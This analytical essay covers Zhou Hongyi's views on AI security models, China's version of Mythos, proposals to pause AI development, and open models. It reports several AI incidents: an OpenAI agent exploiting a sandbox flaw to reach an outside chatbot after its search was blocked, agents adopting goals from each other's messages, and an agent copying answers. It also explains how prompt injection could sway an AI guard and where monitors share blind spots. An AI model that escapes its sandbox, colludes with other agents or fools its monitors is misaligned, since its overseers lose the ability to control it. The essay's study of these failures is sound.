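Zhou calls Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos" and says it has equivalent capabilities. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he described Anthropic's model as a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. He fears "one-way transparency", in which American organisations can scan Chinese systems for flaws but China cannot do the same to American systems.

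In the same June speech, Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in base capability. This is consistent with his claim of equality, which was about the whole system 360 built around the models. He compared Mythos to a top-end chip or a genius hacker, and Tulongfeng to a complete machine or a professional team.

This could be true, since a weaker model with good tools and expert methods may well find more flaws than a stronger one working alone. But Anthropic could give Mythos tools and methods too, and then the better model would probably be ahead again. Zhou also did not say what the 20 to 30 percent measures. Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found "thousands" of major flaws, but the published totals are hard to compare because the two companies searched different software and may count differently. Equality with Mythos remains a sales claim until someone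 runs both systems on the same code, with the same budget, and counts the real flaws and the false alarms.

Success would also create a danger, because a list of ten thousand flaws helps defenders only once someone repairs them. Until then, it would be just as useful to anyone who stole it. Zhou described such tools as a strategic asset for both attack and defence.

### Shared faults, slow people and a seller's interest

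An AI model that monitors an agent may have the same faults as the agent. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions and a security model misses 10 percent of them, letting 100 through. A second security model with the same miss rate but unrelated weaknesses would miss 10 of those 100. If it had the same blind spots as the first, it would miss all 100.

Chinese companies have good reason to worry about this, because many of their models derive from the same earlier models. Light-R1 is an Alibaba model further trained on DeepSeek's answers, and many companies' agents run on models from the same two families. 360 says it developed its security model itself and trained it on its own security data, which should help. It would help more if 360 published how often the guard misses misconduct by agents built on different models.

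An attacker can also target the guard. At a forum in May 2025, covered in 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025), Zhou listed prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model will read, among the weaknesses of large models. A guard has to read whatever the agent writes, so the agent's log could contain such instructions. Some of OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another's messages in July, and a guard that reads such messages could be influenced in the same way.

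Human review is hard to scale. If a company has 1,000 agents that each perform one action a minute, they perform 60,000 an hour. If the guard refers 1 percent of these to a person, reviewers receive 600 cases an hour. A reviewer who needs three minutes per case can handle 20 an hour, so the company needs 30 reviewers on duty at all times. To manage with fewer, it can refer fewer cases and miss more problems, or let the guard decide and have people check afterwards. The second option leaves the decision to AI, which largely abandons Zhou's 2023 principle. The sensible compromise is to let agents carry on with anything that can be undone, but make them wait for a person's approval before they delete records, send money or operate machinery.

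Zhou also gains when people believe his warning. 360's shares rose by as much as 10 percent during the day after he showed the error-prone prototype, and by 5.49 percent on the day Smart Brain opened for testing. In March 2025 he asked the government to support leading companies with complete "security plus AI" products, and asked for an industry alliance to test and promote such products. 360 fits that description, and in June 2026 it founded an alliance of this kind with Chinese software, chip and cloud companies. Zhou himself said in October that American AI companies exaggerate their models' escapes and hacking, partly for publicity.

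Zhou's commercial interest does not make his warning wrong, since OpenAI's records of the July incident did not come from 360. It is a better reason to doubt his proposed solution, because most of the evidence for it comes from the company selling it. 360's own record is also mixed. DoNews reported that a release error in March 2026 exposed the private key of 360's Safe Lobster agent product. Such a key proves that a server is genuine, so a thief could use it to impersonate the server and intercept traffic. 360 cancelled the key's certificate.

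Zhou answers the doubts by saying there is no alternative. He told 钛媒体 that the old approach to network security no longer works, that every shield can be broken and the enemy will get in, and that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control. He is right about speed, since people cannot read 60,000 log entries an hour, and the team that stopped the July intrusion at Hugging Face used AI agents. But his claim that only AI can do this goes too far, because some of the best protection doesn't depend on speed. An agent that was never given the password to the payment system can't use that password, however fast it works. A company can set that limit before the agent starts work, without buying a second model.

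## Whether to slow down, and how Chinese experts differ

Despite his warnings, Zhou has opposed a pause in AI development since the idea drew wide attention in March 2023. He thinks China's rivals are not really slowing down, and he expects defenses against AI to rely on more AI.

### The 2023 letter and Zhou's reply

The argument began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

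Zhou replied on Weibo on 30 March. Jiang quotes him as saying that a moratorium would not hinder China, which was "two years away from where GPT-4 currently is". He thought it was too early to worry about the risks. According to Global Times, he also said that although he worked in security, he firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reports that he based this on his economic claim. In the same post, he predicted that models would become conscious and admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges.

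Zhou rejected a broader pause than the signatories had requested. They wanted a six-month halt only on work above the level of GPT-4 and wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. If Chinese companies were two years behind, as Zhou estimated, they could have kept working throughout the pause and narrowed the gap from about 24 months to 18.

### What still holds in 2026

By Zhou's own account, the two-year gap has closed. In October 2026 he told 钛媒体 that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top tier, partly by learning from the output of other models, and that they were more widely used than American models because they were released openly. A halt at today's frontier could soon bind Chinese companies too, so a pause would set China back more now than in 2023. But China also has more reason to want shared rules, since its models are becoming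 capable of serious damage.

It is no longer too early to worry. 科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) describes how another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The agent had to find the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing and Google and Bing blocked it, so it used a flaw in its sandbox to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alert within 12 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the training job ran for about another two and a half hours.

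Whether it was too early in 2023 is harder to judge. These incidents came more than three years later, which favours Zhou, but safety rules also take years to write. Liang Zheng, a governance researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 in May 2023 that new technologies usually present a "Collingridge dilemma". Regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and afterwards it is often too late or too expensive to act. He was still fairly optimistic. Carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars widely, he said, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later.

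Zhou's claim that lack of development is the greatest security risk has held up best, at least in one sense of the Chinese word 安全, which means both safety and security. The claim is reasonable if Zhou means security against rivals, and in that sense it underlies the case for a Chinese Mythos that Shen reported. But if he means safety from AI itself, faster development can just as easily increase the risk.

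Even the security argument doesn't rule out a pause that everyone observes, since neither country would get ahead. But it would be hard to check that everyone had stopped. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that inspectors can see missile silos, whereas a company can train a model unseen in a private data centre. No accepted inspection body exists, and several generations of models could appear while governments negotiated. These objections are strong against a worldwide halt but weaker against a slowdown at a few large laboratories with outside inspectors on site.

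### Standards instead of a pause

In March 2024, Zhou proposed that China draft security standards for large models and test the models to prevent misuse. China Daily's *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (2024) quotes his warning that criminals could use more realistic deepfakes for fraud, and that AI could become a weapon against a country's political and security systems. He also gave a competitive reason, telling another Chinese outlet that the country should take model security seriously early to avoid restrictions in later international competition.

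The signatories of the 2023 letter had also asked for audits and certification, so they and Zhou disagreed mainly about whether development should wait for these measures. In China Daily's account, Zhou did not say what should happen to a model that fails its test. If the developer has to fix the model before release, the standard is itself a way of slowing down, though only for models that prove dangerous.

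By April 2026 he was presenting his security models in a similar way. 环球网 reported that he told an industry meeting in Beijing the models would let AI develop on condition that it stays under control. His position is consistent if protection improves at least as fast as the danger, but he has not shown that it will.

### The accelerator and the brake

By autumn 2026, the people calling for restraint included heads of the leading American laboratories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Zhou told 钛媒体 that the industry was pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brake.

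He thought some of this was publicity, because a model that escapes or hacks has shown that it is powerful. He also suspected that the leading companies wanted rules strict enough to keep latecomers out, and compared them to nuclear powers eager for a non-proliferation treaty. He thought they also wanted Washington to tighten sanctions and slow the spread of Chinese open models.

Zhou said that some people in China think the danger was invented. Some call the warnings "Star Wars 2.0", after the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and think China should ignore the trap and keep going. Others say that American companies need a scapegoat for investments that do not pay. Zhou found some sense in the trap theory but thought it one-sided. He believed that the danger of losing control is real, although less mysterious than the Americans make it sound, and that China should prepare for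 the worse case.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the following month, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He believes companies can build AI safely, but only if they slow down enough during the most dangerous stretch. He proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

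Amodei openly confirms part of Zhou's suspicion, since he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it works with China on safety. The charge of shutting out rivals fits his proposal less well, because a speed limit on the strongest models holds back the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. Audit costs could still burden small companies more, and export controls do hold back Chinese companies.

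The commercial motive is plausible too. Fudan University notes that Anthropic published an earlier call for a coordinated slowdown or pause on 4 June 2026, three days after it filed confidentially to go public. On 9 June it released two new models. But 科技日报 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some training in September after safety incidents, so they did more than call for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Even a sincere company in that position would keep accelerating while it asked for a slowdown.

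Zhou and Amodei agree more than Zhou's tone suggests. Neither wants a general pause or his own country to fall behind, and Amodei also counts AI among the best defences against badly built AI. They differ most over recursive self-improvement. Zhou fears it too, but relies on security models to contain the result. Those models might improve as fast as other AI, but the people who check them would not. His own reasoning therefore supports a limit on recursive self-improvement specifically.

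### Open models and misuse

Zhou's support for open models is the hardest part of his position to reconcile with his warnings. In October 2026, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its software for running models more efficiently, he argued for "sovereign AI", in which users control the model, the computing power and the data. According to 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026), he compared rented AI to a tap that someone else controls. The supplier can raise the price, or change the service and halt the customer's business. 360 sells a system for companies that want to avoid this.

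Chinese experts share the fear of open source that Zhou, in the 钛媒体 interview, described as American. He said Americans talk about open source like nuclear proliferation because a petty criminal with a hacking AI could launch an attack. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a roadmap for technical standards that Chinese government bodies released in September 2025. Its drafters warn that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a fault in an open model can spread to every product built on it. They propose little beyond better assessment of such faults.

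Zhou thinks people can isolate misuse. That is plausible when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can close a criminal's account. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a user with some skill can train away its refusals.

Zhou could reply that general models should be open and hacking systems closed. Mythos weakens that distinction because, by his own account, its hacking ability came with its skill at code. Closed release also means that defenders without access need another tool. According to Fudan University, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and later to about 150, including NATO. A sensible compromise would be to test each model's hacking ability and openly release only models that score below a set level. Zhou's 2024 proposal could provide the tests, but China would then have to withhold some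 of its best models from open release.

### Replies to Zhou and other Chinese positions

Few people seem to have answered Zhou by name on these questions. The most direct challenge came from Liu Xiangming, the 钛媒体 co-founder who interviewed him in October. Liu told Zhou that he was using "loss of control" differently from the American companies, which were talking about attacks and future harm to humanity. Zhou conceded a slight difference. The difference matters because if loss of control includes an agent copying answers from a folder, it can be certain to happen without being a reason for a pause. DoNews's list of headlines about Zhou includes disputes over cars and programmers' jobs, but none over slowing AI. Replies from ordinary users are also hard to find.

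Other Chinese experts have addressed the same question without mentioning Zhou. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter. In 文汇报's *对话曾毅* (2023), he said that companies were rushing into large models while few discussed how to prevent the risks. He considered a six-month pause necessary but not long enough, though he also said that AI at that stage only seemed intelligent and had no real understanding. Zhou, by contrast, opposed a pause even though he expected machines to become conscious.

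One signatory quoted in South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models better, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opposed it, arguing that human civilisation should be able to move forward. That argument would apply to halting any technology, however dangerous.

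Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the letter but later took a position close to Zhou Hongyi's. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports his view that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. It also notes that his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which implies slowing capability whenever safety falls behind. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, years before Zhou Hongyi stopped relying on consciousness.

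Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Such deception would be a problem for Zhou's security models, which rely partly on an agent's stated reasoning. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes Yao's warning and Zeng's April 2026 statement that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, chose statements that favour coordination, so its collection can't show how common these views are.

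Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, calls it a misconception to equate general AI with big data, computing power and large models (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). He prefers systems that learn large tasks from little data, and complains of an American narrative in which chips and computing power are barriers that other countries cannot cross. If he is right, falling behind in large models would hurt China less than Zhou fears. The models could still be dangerous even if they aren't general AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into real systems.

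### Students and officials

In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems (*Survey*, 2024). More students opposed the pause than supported it, whereas majorities were in favour in two American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite.

| Survey | For a pause, percent | Against, percent |
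|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua and Peking students | 35 | 43 |
| US adults, YouGov | 58–61 | 19–23 |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities | 51 | 25 |

About 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, so at least 28 percent must have both opposed a pause and favoured regulation, as Zhou did that spring. About 61 percent doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li caution that students may have given answers they thought acceptable, especially on regulation and cooperation. The students also came from two elite universities and answered two years before the incidents of 2026.

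Zhou's mix of rapid development, standards and emergency stops is close to official policy, which also combines development with control. Framework 2.0 calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to risk. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for constantly refined measures against loss of control.

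Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would give both countries practice in reporting failures to each other, which they would need for any verifiable slowdown, though it would not limit how fast either country builds.
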